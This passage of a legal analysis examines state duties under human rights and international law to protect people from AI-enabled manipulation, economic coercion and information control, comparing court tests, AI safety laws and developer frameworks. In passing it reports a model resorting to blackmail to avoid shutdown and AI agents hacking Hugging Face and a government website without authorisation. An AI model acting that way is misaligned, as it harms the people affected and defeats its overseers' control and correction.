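An association of voters or benefit claimants might try to use the same reasoning against a government that ignores AI-enabled harm. But the judges developed these rules specifically for climate change, and they relied on an extensive scientific consensus and on goals that states had already accepted. Researchers have no comparable agreement about how much a disinformation campaign changes people's choices, and governments have set no target for reducing disinformation.

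### Bradshaw and foreign interference in elections

A year later, the European Court of Human Rights considered disinformation directly in *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025). The applicants, Ben Bradshaw, Caroline Lucas and Alyn Smith, were members of the British Parliament when they applied. They relied on what they saw as credible evidence of Russian interference in the 2014 Scottish independence referendum, the 2016 Brexit referendum and the 2019 general election. The tactics they described included disinformation, cyber-attacks, troll farms (groups that post in bulk to manipulate public debate) and "hack and leak" operations, in which intruders steal documents and publish them.

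Two parliamentary committees had reported on the threat. The government considered it "almost certain" that Russian actors had tried to interfere in the 2019 election by amplifying leaked government documents online. It also referred to attacks intended to overwhelm political parties' websites and to suspicious emails sent to candidates. But it had told one of the committees that it had seen no evidence of Russia successfully using disinformation to influence British democracy.

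The applicants wanted an independent investigation and stronger laws. They complained that no single body was legally responsible for stopping foreign interference, that online political advertisements did not have to identify who paid for them, and that social media companies had no duty to cooperate with intelligence agencies. British judges refused to let the challenge proceed. One saw no basis for claiming that the interference had affected anyone's right to vote or stand for election.

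In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that human rights law could require a state to protect its voters from foreign interference. Article 3 of the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to hold free elections to the legislature under conditions that ensure "the free expression of the opinion of the people". Most earlier violations involved a state's own conduct, such as barring a candidate or breaking its own electoral law. Under the ruling, a state may also have to take protective measures, and keep them under review, if there is a real risk that a hostile state's interference will impair the "very essence" of electors' rights and make those rights ineffective.

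The applicants also argued for a separate duty to investigate, like the one that follows a suspicious death. The judges rejected this argument because such duties mostly arose from crimes against individuals or serious injuries to them. They added that a flagrant failure to investigate credible allegations could still count against a state if it prevented the state from protecting voters.

The judges found that the interference was intense enough that it could impair the essence of the right. They could not tell how much it had influenced voters, because economic, social and psychological factors also affect how people vote. They did not think a state had to wait for certainty before defending its elections. But the danger to the right also depended on the country's defences.

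The judges gave states wide latitude in choosing those defences. Governments broadly agreed that interference was serious but disagreed on how to respond. Measures against false information can themselves violate freedom of expression, and the judges recalled that Russia had violated the Convention by making organisations, media outlets and individuals carry the label "foreign agents".

The judges found shortcomings in the British government's first response but regarded the two committees' inquiries as thorough and independent. Parliament had then passed laws on elections in 2022 and on national security and online safety in 2023. Among other things, these laws required digital campaign material to name its promoter, created an offence of foreign interference and established a register of foreign influence. The government had also set up a counter-disinformation unit and a task force on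 defending democracy. All seven judges found no violation, because any remaining failings were not grave enough to impair the essence of the right.

An assessor using this test therefore has to examine how the targeted state responded as well as the attack itself. If a foreign agency uses AI to send voters false polling dates, and election officials correct the messages within hours, most people can still vote. If officials know about the messages and do nothing while a large share of voters stay home, the case for a violation is much stronger.

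### The concurring opinion and the criticism

Judge András Jakab agreed with the outcome but thought the court should have given states clearer guidance. He wanted it to distinguish the measures the Convention prohibits, such as foreign agent laws, from those it permits and those it requires. He thought some of the British measures might be obligations and not just good practice. He also argued that states could defend themselves more strongly against interference from less democratic countries.

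Jakab thought that false information could become so abundant that it violated people's right to receive information. He rejected filtering before publication but suggested other measures, including labels that distinguish real people from bots, a delay before posts appear, a ban on political advertising aimed at very small groups, and access to platform data for researchers. He wanted chatbot providers to take precautions against campaigns that deliberately feed falsehoods into their systems. He wrote in his non-binding opinion that none of these measures follows directly from the Convention, but that states must consider such options openly and update their rules regularly.

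De Naeyer (2026), in *The Bradshaw Show*, reports that the court refused the applicants' request to refer the case to the Grand Chamber, which made the judgment final. Her main criticism is that states now know they must do something about foreign interference but have little idea what. She adds that the judges never decided whether the applicants met the Convention's requirement that they be victims. Because the judges still examined the complaint so fully, she thinks other representatives may be able to bring similar claims on behalf of the electorate.

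Another criticism is that the judges relied on Britain's new offences without testing them against the right to free expression, even though they cited UN advice against criminalising disinformation. De Naeyer reads this as implicit approval. She also says a state violates the duty only through "flagrant failure", which may overstate how hard it is to prove a violation. The judges used that phrase for a failure to investigate, not for every failure to protect voters.

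The largest gap is disinformation by a country's own politicians or government, which the case did not raise. Older case law offers limited help. In a 2012 judgment on biased television coverage of Russia's 2003 parliamentary election, the court recognised a duty to open the media to different viewpoints but found that Russia had done enough. The right also covers only elections to a legislature. De Naeyer notes that the court rejected a complaint about Romania's annulled presidential election for this reason, and that the Scottish and European referendums also fell outside the right.

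### Freedom of thought

The covenant on civil and political rights has a wider reach. Article 25 protects participation in public affairs as well as voting. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, wrote in 1996 that voters should be able to form opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind". The committee's interpretations carry weight but do not bind states as a court judgment does.

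Outside elections, people can rely on freedom of thought (article 18) and the right to hold opinions without interference (article 19). States may restrict speech for certain reasons, such as public safety, but the committee allows no restriction on what people think. These rights could help the mothers who receive synthetic videos of their missing sons, even if their suffering is not severe enough for a crime against humanity. Just Security also connects the right to form opinions freely with AI agents that manipulate people. It cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down.

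Manipulation is hard to distinguish from persuasion. Advertisers, preachers and politicians all try to change people's minds, and the absolute right to freedom of thought cannot prohibit every attempt. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that the right should protect people from impermissible alteration of their thoughts. He considered factors including consent, concealment and unequal power. By these criteria, a system that secretly infers a person's fears and writes messages to exploit them is a much stronger candidate for a violation than open propaganda. However, judges have seldom decided cases on freedom of thought alone, so these factors are not settled law.

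Human rights law covers information control more clearly, because article 19 expressly protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A state that blocks a website or shuts down a network must show that the restriction is permitted by law and necessary for a legitimate aim.

### The rights to food and social security

A government that stops protesters' benefits until they sign a loyalty pledge may be guilty of persecution, but only if the deprivation is severe and linked to another crime. Under the covenant on economic and social rights, claimants do not have to prove either point. Article 9 protects social security, and article 11 protects an adequate standard of living, including food. States may fulfil these rights gradually as their resources allow, but the ban on discrimination, including over political opinion, applies immediately.

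In 1999 the committee that monitors this covenant wrote that nobody should use food as an instrument of political or economic pressure. In 2008 it wrote that a state may withdraw or suspend benefits only on reasonable grounds set out in national law, and with due process. The loyalty pledge fails this test because political obedience is not a reasonable ground for paying or refusing a benefit.

These rules also cover errors. The families whom the fraud software wrongly cut off should have received notice, an explanation and a way to appeal, whatever the ministry intended. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites related concerns that algorithms used in social security decisions can interfere with various social rights, and that automated credit scores can affect access to jobs and housing. If a private employer or bank causes the loss, the state may have to regulate that business, but the business's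 own duties are a separate matter.

Enforcement is weaker than at the Strasbourg court. The committee can hear individual complaints only against states that have accepted an optional procedure, and most states have not. Claimants in those states may have to rely on national courts, which do not always allow lawsuits based on economic rights.

### Prohibited intervention and economic pressure

Human rights treaties mainly govern how a state treats people under its jurisdiction. If a foreign government is responsible for the harm, the affected state may have a stronger claim of its own under the rule against intervention.

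The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had armed, trained and financed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The judges held that an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion on a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its political system, economic system or foreign policy. They considered coercion particularly obvious when a state uses force or supports armed subversion, and found that American support for the contras had broken the rule.

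Nicaragua also complained of economic pressure. The United States had stopped economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar import quota by 90 percent and, in 1985, imposed a general trade embargo. The court did not regard these measures as a breach of the customary rule against intervention, and gave little explanation. But it found that the embargo violated a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. An assessor should therefore look for a trade or investment treaty before concluding that economic pressure is lawful.

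The *Nicaragua* judgment makes it hard to challenge automated economic coercion from abroad if the coercing state only withholds its own trade. For example, a government could order its banks to use software that blocks every payment to a rival country. The rival may still have a remedy under recent anti-coercion laws. It has a better argument under *Nicaragua* if foreign operatives break into its payment system and freeze pensions until it changes an alliance, because they are disabling the rival's own system to force a decision it is entitled to make freely.

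### Whether information operations are coercive

Lawyers disagree about whether one state can coerce another by deceiving its people. On a narrow view, coercion means forcing a government to do something against its will. Deception may not meet that test, because a voter who believes a lie still makes a choice, and the government may not know that anyone has tried to influence it. On a broader view, a state coerces another by taking away its control over a matter such as an election, whether or not it makes a demand.

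The British government has moved towards the broader view. In a 2022 speech, the Attorney General, Suella Braverman, described coercion as depriving a state of its freedom of control. Her examples of cyber operations that could break the rule included disrupting essential medical services, energy supplies, financial systems and elections. Just Security also lists the use of AI agents to interfere in democratic processes abroad among the conduct that international law prohibits, but it does not explain when such interference becomes coercive.

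Changing the vote count is the easiest case, because it replaces the voters' decision. Sending out false polling dates is similar, since people who miss the election have no vote to count. The hard case is a campaign of invented stories about a candidate, written by AI and posted under thousands of false names. Everyone can still vote, and no one can say how many people would have voted differently without it. The narrow view would exclude this campaign, while the broader view might include it if it were covert and large enough. Supporters of the broader view have not agreed on where to set the limit.

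A 1936 convention on broadcasting regulates false content directly. Its parties must stop transmissions from their territory that incite people elsewhere to acts against internal order, and certain harmful broadcasts that they know or should know to be false. The United States never joined and several Western countries later withdrew, so the treaty is weak evidence of a general rule.

Experts have tried to clarify the law without waiting for a new treaty. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* describes the Oxford Process, a group that international lawyers including Harold Koh formed during the COVID-19 pandemic. More than 100 experts signed each of its statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations, including those against elections. The statements do not bind governments. The group also plans to address AI. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International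 Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, cite technology leaders' warnings about AI as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it.

### Preventing significant cross-border harm

A state can also break international law by failing to control people on its territory. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. Environmental law includes a related duty to prevent activities in one country from causing significant harm in another.

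The court applied this duty to climate change in a July 2025 advisory opinion, which the UN General Assembly had requested two years earlier. It did so even though some governments had argued that the duty did not suit a harm with so many contributors around the world. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) reports that the judges unanimously affirmed an obligation to prevent significant environmental harm.

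According to E-International Relations' *Climate Justice after the ICJ* (2025), states must use all means at their disposal to prevent such harm, which in practice means regulating private companies. UNRIC's *Climate* adds that they must cooperate in good faith. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains that states owe the duty to the international community as a whole. An advisory opinion authoritatively states duties that already bind states, though the opinion itself is not binding in the way a judgment is.

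The opinion concerned the environment, but extending it to AI is attractive because one company's system can harm people in a hundred countries without the company's home government intending it. When the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles on preventing cross-border harm in 2001, it limited them to activities with physical consequences, and its commentary excluded harm from monetary and socio-economic policies. The articles would therefore leave out most manipulation and economic coercion, though they might cover an AI agent that damages a foreign power grid.

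The *Corfu Channel* rule can cover more than physical damage, but only when an act is contrary to another state's rights. A government that complains about a disinformation campaign must therefore show which right the campaign violated. Governments disagree about whether the rule creates a binding due diligence duty online. France and the Netherlands accept one, while Britain and Israel doubt there is enough state practice to establish it. Just Security claims only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow people to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory.

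*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* tries to overcome scientific uncertainty with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The paper argues that the principle already covers public health as well as the environment, and that AI developers should have to understand the dangers of their products before releasing them. On a weaker reading, the principle only allows governments to regulate before the evidence is complete.

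Critics of precaution answer that AI has definite benefits, while its catastrophic risks are speculative. The legal basis for precaution is also uncertain. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of law. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof. The case for precaution is strongest when people could die and nobody could undo the damage. It is much weaker for disinformation, because a government that restricts speech before it has evidence of harm may violate freedom of expression.

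### Sovereignty and AI agents that act without orders

Tsvetelina van Benthem examines another possible duty, to respect other states' sovereignty, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026). Under the Tallinn Manual, a state violates another's sovereignty if it infringes the other state's territorial integrity or interferes with its inherently governmental functions. The affected state does not have to prove coercion, so the rule could cover operations that are not prohibited intervention. However, governments dispute whether it exists as a separate rule, and Britain, for example, does not accept that it does.

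The scope of governmental functions is also uncertain. Just Security includes healthcare, education, transport and financial services, even when private entities provide them. That list is broad, since private companies in many countries run hospitals and banks as ordinary businesses. Holding an election is much more clearly a governmental function. Interfering with election officials' systems fits the rule well, but it is less clear that persuading voters with lies interferes with the state's own work.

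AI agents can also cause harm that nobody ordered. EJIL: Talk! lists several incidents from 2026, including one in which OpenAI agents compromised the AI company Hugging Face and another in which an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation. Van Benthem asks what would happen if a state deployed a defensive AI system that attacked another country without the operators' knowledge. The answer depends partly on whether a state can breach the duty to respect sovereignty without intending to, which remains unsettled.

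If a company operates the agent, the injured state's claim against the company's home government would have to focus on that government's failure to regulate or supervise. Just Security points out that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm. After the incidents of 2026, a government would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen an agent breaking into a foreign system, even if it could not have predicted the target.

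### How the tests compare with the four crimes

None of these tests requires an individual with criminal intent or a widespread attack on civilians, so each can apply where the four crimes do not.

| Test | What it covers that the four crimes do not | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Osman test | A known threat to life from a rumour or a private attacker, even in a single incident | Loss of votes, income or information that endangers nobody's life |
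| KlimaSeniorinnen | A state's failure to reduce a serious harm with many causes | Probably most AI harms, unless judges extend the reasoning beyond climate change |
| Bradshaw | Foreign interference that threatens the essence of the right to vote | Referendums, most presidential elections and weaker interference; disinformation by a state's own leaders remains unsettled |
| Freedom of thought | Hidden manipulation, including outside elections | Open propaganda; the line between manipulation and persuasion is unclear |
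| Rights to food and social security | Arbitrary or mistaken loss of support, without a death or a persecutor | Victims in states that have not joined the treaty or provide no effective remedy |
| Prohibited intervention | Non-violent coercion of one state by another | A government's treatment of its own people, most refusals to trade, and perhaps deception that leaves voters free to choose |
| Prevention of cross-border harm | A state's failure to control private actors whose activities injure people abroad | Harm within one country, and perhaps all harm without physical effects |

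## How severe, widespread and likely a harm must be

A harm can be of the kind a duty covers but too slight, too limited or too unlikely to trigger it. The duties to protect set this threshold in words, not numbers. A crime against humanity requires a "widespread or systematic" attack. The Osman test requires a "real and immediate" risk to life, and the Bradshaw test requires a real risk to the essence of the right to vote. In 2001 the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty wrote that "large scale" loss of life could justify military force, but it declined to say how many deaths it meant.

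Some recent AI laws set numerical thresholds for harm, such as 50 people dead or injured, or a billion dollars of damage. Legislators chose these figures to decide which risks an AI company must plan for and report. The figures do not determine when a state must protect people, though officials may be tempted to use them for that purpose because they are precise.

### Severity, numbers, reversibility and probability

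Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies judge a harm by how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. Someone assessing a state's duties can use the same measures and also consider how likely the harm is.

Severity concerns how badly a harm affects each person. The assessor identifies the right at stake and estimates how much of it the person has lost. The same act can affect people very differently. If a benefit stops for three weeks, someone with savings is inconvenienced, while someone without them may go hungry. It is best to assess severity before counting victims, because otherwise a minor harm could be rated as severe just because it affects many people.

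The number of victims matters more for some duties than for others. A single person can bring a human rights complaint, so a high number of victims makes a case more urgent but is not required. For crimes against humanity, judges have set no minimum number of victims. In genocide law, the part of the group that the perpetrator wants to destroy must be substantial, and judges consider both its size and its share of the whole group. For example, three thousand people are a tiny part of a large nation but may be most of a small minority.

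It is easy to mistake the number of people that mass manipulation reaches for the number it harms. A million voters may receive a false polling date, but only those who stay at home because of it lose their vote. The number reached is still useful for a forecast.

Many non-kinetic harms are reversible at first but later become permanent. A ministry can repay a month of missed benefits, but it cannot easily return a home to a family it has made bankrupt, and nobody can rerun an election after the winner has governed for four years. An assessor should record the date by which the harm will become permanent, such as the day evictions begin, and treat it as the deadline for a decision.

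Probability matters only for harms that have not happened yet. Estimating it often means multiplying several probabilities. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a foreign agency will send out false polling dates, and a 10 percent chance that officials would then fail to correct them in time. The chance that many people lose their vote is 5 percent. Whether that is enough depends on how severe the harm would be. In a 2012 guide to the Guiding Principles, the UN human rights office treated severity as more important than probability, so a small chance of many deaths needs attention before a large chance of minor losses.

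### Deaths and dollars in American state laws

California's SB 53, the first American state law of its kind, has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that train "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Covered companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results in a single incident. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The model must also have done one of three things:

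- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The law does not require the harm to have any particular probability. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

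The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition, and under both laws a fall in share prices does not count as property damage. If an AI agent faked a bank's collapse and crashed share prices, investors' losses would not count toward the billion dollars. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and its final, amended version in March 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois passed a third law in July 2026, but National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that most of its duties begin in 2028.

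The California and New York thresholds both changed during drafting. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that the first version of the New York law counted death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property". An earlier California bill used similar wording, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators later halved the casualty threshold but narrowed the wording on economic loss. A family whose benefits stop has plainly lost a right to money, but whether it has lost property is less clear, even though both final laws include intangible property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court compared welfare benefits to property, but it was deciding whether claimants deserved a hearing, and a court might not apply the comparison to an AI safety law.

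New York's first version also covered any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if an AI system committed it with limited human intervention. The final list contains only murder, assault, extortion, theft and cyberattacks. Extortion could include some automated economic coercion. No crime on the list corresponds to deceiving voters or censoring a population, so these harms count only if they occur through a cyberattack or a loss of control and cause the required deaths or damage.

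Some reporting duties have a lower threshold. Developers in California and New York must report a "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control that injures even one person. They have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if lives are in imminent danger.

A different New York law sets a threshold for manipulation that does not depend on the number of casualties. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that in October 2026 the governor signed a chatbot law, effective June 2027, that restricts emotionally manipulative responses to minors. The law protects individual children who use chatbots and does not address campaigns aimed at a whole population.

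### Manipulation in European Union law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how they can comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories to the code's safety and security chapter must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk, then decide whether it is acceptable.

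The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, by persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition does not require deaths or financial loss. It is much closer to the harm at issue than the American definition, but it leaves the company to decide how much distortion is too much. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025), a network of democracy-support organisations, welcomed the reference to manipulation but found the wording too vague to capture the risks to elections and civic participation.

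Economic coercion and information control are not among the four risks, but ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, notes that signatories must also look for other risks to fundamental rights and to society. Freedom of information and social security are in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so a company could identify a risk to either. It would have more discretion over whether to do so than it has with manipulation.

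The AI Act itself bans some uses of AI outright. Since February 2025, article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four conditions are met:

1. The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
2. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. It leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
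4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

In guidelines from the same month, the Commission counted financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury, and named scale, duration and reversibility among the factors that determine whether harm is significant. Of the legal thresholds compared here, only this one applies directly to manipulation and combines a qualitative test of severity with a test of probability. Its weakness is the third condition, because it is hard to show that a false story changed how anyone voted.

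Article 5 also bans some social scoring, in which a system rates people by their behaviour over time and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting. A government could break this rule by cutting people's benefits because of a score based on whether they attended protests. The act has no general ban on blocking or filtering information, and it exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

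The EU amended the act in 2026. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* reports that since December 2, 2026, article 5 has also banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. The amendments kept the ban on manipulation but postponed the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems until December 2027. Those rules cover AI that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits, and AI meant to influence elections. Until then, benefit claimants and voters in the EU have to rely more on article 5 and on human rights law.

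### Developers' own frameworks

AI companies also set thresholds for their own models. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists capabilities that require extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company therefore assesses what a model could do before anyone has used it in a campaign.

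OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would handle it through its usage rules. The new version also limited the framework to severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A risk also had to be measurable, and its effects either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow loss of trust in elections would be hard to fit under those criteria.

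An AI safety researcher outside the company told Fortune (2025) that the change seemed reasonable because persuasion is difficult to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a biological weapon. This is a fair argument about pre-release testing, but it means only that a company needs another way to detect the harm, not that the harm is less serious.

OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as a systemic risk. OpenAI divides the other three EU risks into tiers of increasing capability, but it has no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It estimates the severity and probability of the other risks but is still developing a way to assess manipulation.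 In the meantime, it regards monitoring after release as the better safeguard. It has not said how much manipulation would stop it from releasing a model.

The table shows which harms each line could catch.

| Line | Mass manipulation | Automated economic coercion | Information control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Rarely; only through a listed kind of model conduct that causes the required casualties or property loss | Unsupervised extortion or theft by a frontier model, if losses or casualties are high enough | Rarely; for example, a cyberattack on communications that causes the required harm |
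| EU code of practice | Yes, as one of the four named risks | Possibly, as another risk to fundamental rights or society | Possibly, by the same route |
| AI Act, article 5 | Yes, if it distorts decisions and significant harm is likely | Some cases, through the bans on social scoring and manipulation | No general ban |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Yes, if a model could cause severe harm in high-stakes settings | Not as a separate category | Not as a separate category |
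| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | No longer a tracked category | Not as a separate category | Not as a separate category |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Yes, but without tiers | Extortion by an autonomous model, under loss of control | Not as a separate category |

### A harm below the line

In the earlier example, fraud-detection software wrongly cut off 40,000 families. Suppose officials correct the mistake after ten months. Each family has lost $500 a month. During that time, 6,000 families are evicted, 700 children enter state care and 12 people die after going without medicine.

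The missing payments add up to 40,000 × $500 × 10, or $200 million. Even if a court counted them as property, they would be a fifth of the $1 billion threshold in the California and New York laws, which it would take 200,000 families to reach. The 12 deaths are also well below the threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured.

A larger disaster would probably not qualify either. A program that scores benefit claims is far smaller than a frontier model. Officials supervised it, at least on paper, and a mistaken refusal is neither extortion nor theft. If the ministry had wrongly refused claims on purpose, the case would be even less like the unsupervised conduct in these laws, because people would have directed it.

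The harm is severe, because families lost their food and homes. It affects perhaps 120,000 people, most of them from one minority. The ministry can refund the money, but it cannot undo the deaths or the months that the children spent away from their parents. Probability is no longer in question, because the harm has already happened. The state's duty to act began long before the twelfth death, and it has a clear case to answer under the rights to social security and an adequate standard of living.

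The American laws were not written for this case, so they can't be faulted for missing it. But an official would be wrong to read "below the catastrophic threshold" in a company's report as evidence that people need no protection.

### The UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes

Early warning requires a different kind of threshold, since its purpose is to identify danger before the harm has grown large. The UN's main tool for this is the Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes, which its Office on Genocide Prevention and the Responsibility to Protect published in 2014 to replace a narrower version from 2009. It contains 14 risk factors:

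- Eight apply to all atrocity crimes: armed conflict or other instability; a record of serious rights violations; weak state structures; motives or incentives; capacity to commit the crimes; a lack of mitigating factors; enabling circumstances or preparatory action; and triggering events.
- Two concern genocide: tension or discrimination between groups, and signs of intent to destroy a protected group.
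- Two concern crimes against humanity: signs of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and signs of a plan or policy to carry one out.
- Two concern war crimes: serious threats to people whom humanitarian law protects, and serious threats to humanitarian or peacekeeping operations.

Each factor has a list of more specific indicators, but analysts do not add these up into a score. The danger is generally greater when more factors are present, though not all of them need to be. Analysts have to interpret the factors in light of a country's history and politics. UN investigators have used the framework in Burundi and Myanmar.

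Manipulation, economic coercion and information control can all count as warning signs. The framework's indicators of preparatory action include strict control of communication channels, hate propaganda against protected groups, and life-threatening living conditions. A communications shutdown too brief to be a crime may still matter if it comes just after the government has armed a militia. Harms that would fail the tests for the four crimes count only as evidence that one of those crimes may follow. The framework is not designed to assess a stolen election or a wave of evictions in a country with no sign of coming violence.

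D'Alessandra and Gildea examined six of the 14 factors in *Technological Change and the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* (2022) to see whether technology had made them outdated. They found most of the framework still useful. The main gap they found was in the factor on capacity, which covers personnel, weapons, training, money and habits of obedience but does not mention the ability to track and target victims. They cited China's surveillance of the Uyghurs and the Myanmar military's use of drones, phone-cracking tools and hacking software.

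The omission matters because surveillance can replace some of the people whom perpetrators once needed. An analyst may think a government with a small police force is incapable of persecuting a scattered minority until they learn that it can locate every member by phone. The framework partly addresses this, since its indicators of capacity include companies that give perpetrators technical support. But an analyst who follows those indicators could miss a system that the government built itself. They could also miss a central payment system that can stop one group's wages, an example that D'Alessandra and Gildea did not discuss.

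They also recommended guidance on detecting each risk, for example by tracking investment in surveillance technology and monitoring dehumanising speech. They thought deepfakes could be a form of preparatory action, because a deepfake of an attack could help perpetrators mobilise supporters quickly. They warned against treating every purchase of AI surveillance as a sign of atrocities, since many states use it lawfully. They considered it a better sign whether safeguards exist before and after a government installs the system.

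The 2014 text still seems to be current, as no revised edition had appeared by 2025. Until the UN changes it, an assessor can add two questions under capacity about who can find a group's members and who can cut them off from money or communication.

### False alarms and late action

Any warning threshold will produce errors, because a low one leads governments to act against harms that were never going to happen and a high one leads them to wait until people have died.

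False alarms are common even with a good warning system, because atrocities are rare. A hypothetical system covers 200 countries, in two of which mass killing will begin within a year. It detects 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other countries. On average, it will issue 1.8 correct warnings and 9.9 false ones, so a given warning has about a 15 percent chance of being right. D'Alessandra and Gildea added that false positives can worsen tension between groups. A public warning that one community is preparing violence may lead another to arm itself.

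Acting on a false alarm can also cause direct harm. Sanctions may impoverish people who were in no danger, and a government that blocks a messaging service to stop a rumour also cuts off the doctors, journalists and relatives who use it. Repeated false alarms make people less likely to believe the next warning. A disinformation law passed in a false emergency may also remain available to a later government that wants to silence its critics.

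Waiting carries different risks. The dead cannot be compensated, and measures that would have worked early, such as mediation or a correction on local radio, may be useless once killing has begun. With automated systems, evidence may also be lost during the delay if engineers overwrite logs or retrain a model. The UN's inaction in Rwanda in 1994 is the standard example of waiting too long.

It is often hard to tell afterwards which error a government made. In March 2011, the Security Council authorised force in Libya as Muammar Gaddafi's troops approached Benghazi. Five years later, the Foreign Affairs Committee of the British House of Commons concluded that the threat to civilians had been overstated and that the British government had failed to recognise this. Others still believe that the intervention prevented a massacre. An intervention that prevents a massacre can look the same as a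 response to a false alarm, because no massacre happens in either case.

A simple calculation helps to decide how much certainty to require. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is correct, *H* the harm that a measure would prevent if it is, and *C* the combined expense and harm of the measure itself, including harm to people's rights. The measure is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, which means that *p* must be greater than *C* ÷ *H*. If *C* is one hundredth of *H*, the probability must be above 1 percent. If *C* is half of *H*, it must be above 50 percent.

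For example, a regulator hears that a new benefits system may wrongly reject one minority's claims, and estimates a 15 percent chance that the warning is right. Having clerks check every rejection for a month is cheap and easy to stop, so the regulator should order it. Shutting the system down without a replacement would require much better evidence, because it could leave every claimant unpaid.

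The calculation is limited because nobody can put a reliable price on a vote or a life, and the probabilities are often guesses. A favourable result does not make a measure lawful. A government also cannot use the calculation to excuse itself from a duty that already applies, such as the duty to prevent genocide once there is a serious risk of it.

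## Assessing mass manipulation

An assessor judging whether a manipulation campaign has crossed a threshold would ideally know how many people it reached, how many changed their minds, what they did as a result, and whom that harmed. Researchers have measured changes of mind in very large experiments, but they know less about what people do afterwards, and very little about how AI-enabled campaigns have affected real elections or violence.

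### The Science and Nature experiments

In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* each published a major study of political persuasion by chatbots. The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a particular position. The study covered 707 issues and compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

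In the average condition, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position. The researchers estimated that a system designed for maximum persuasion would move them 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original effect.

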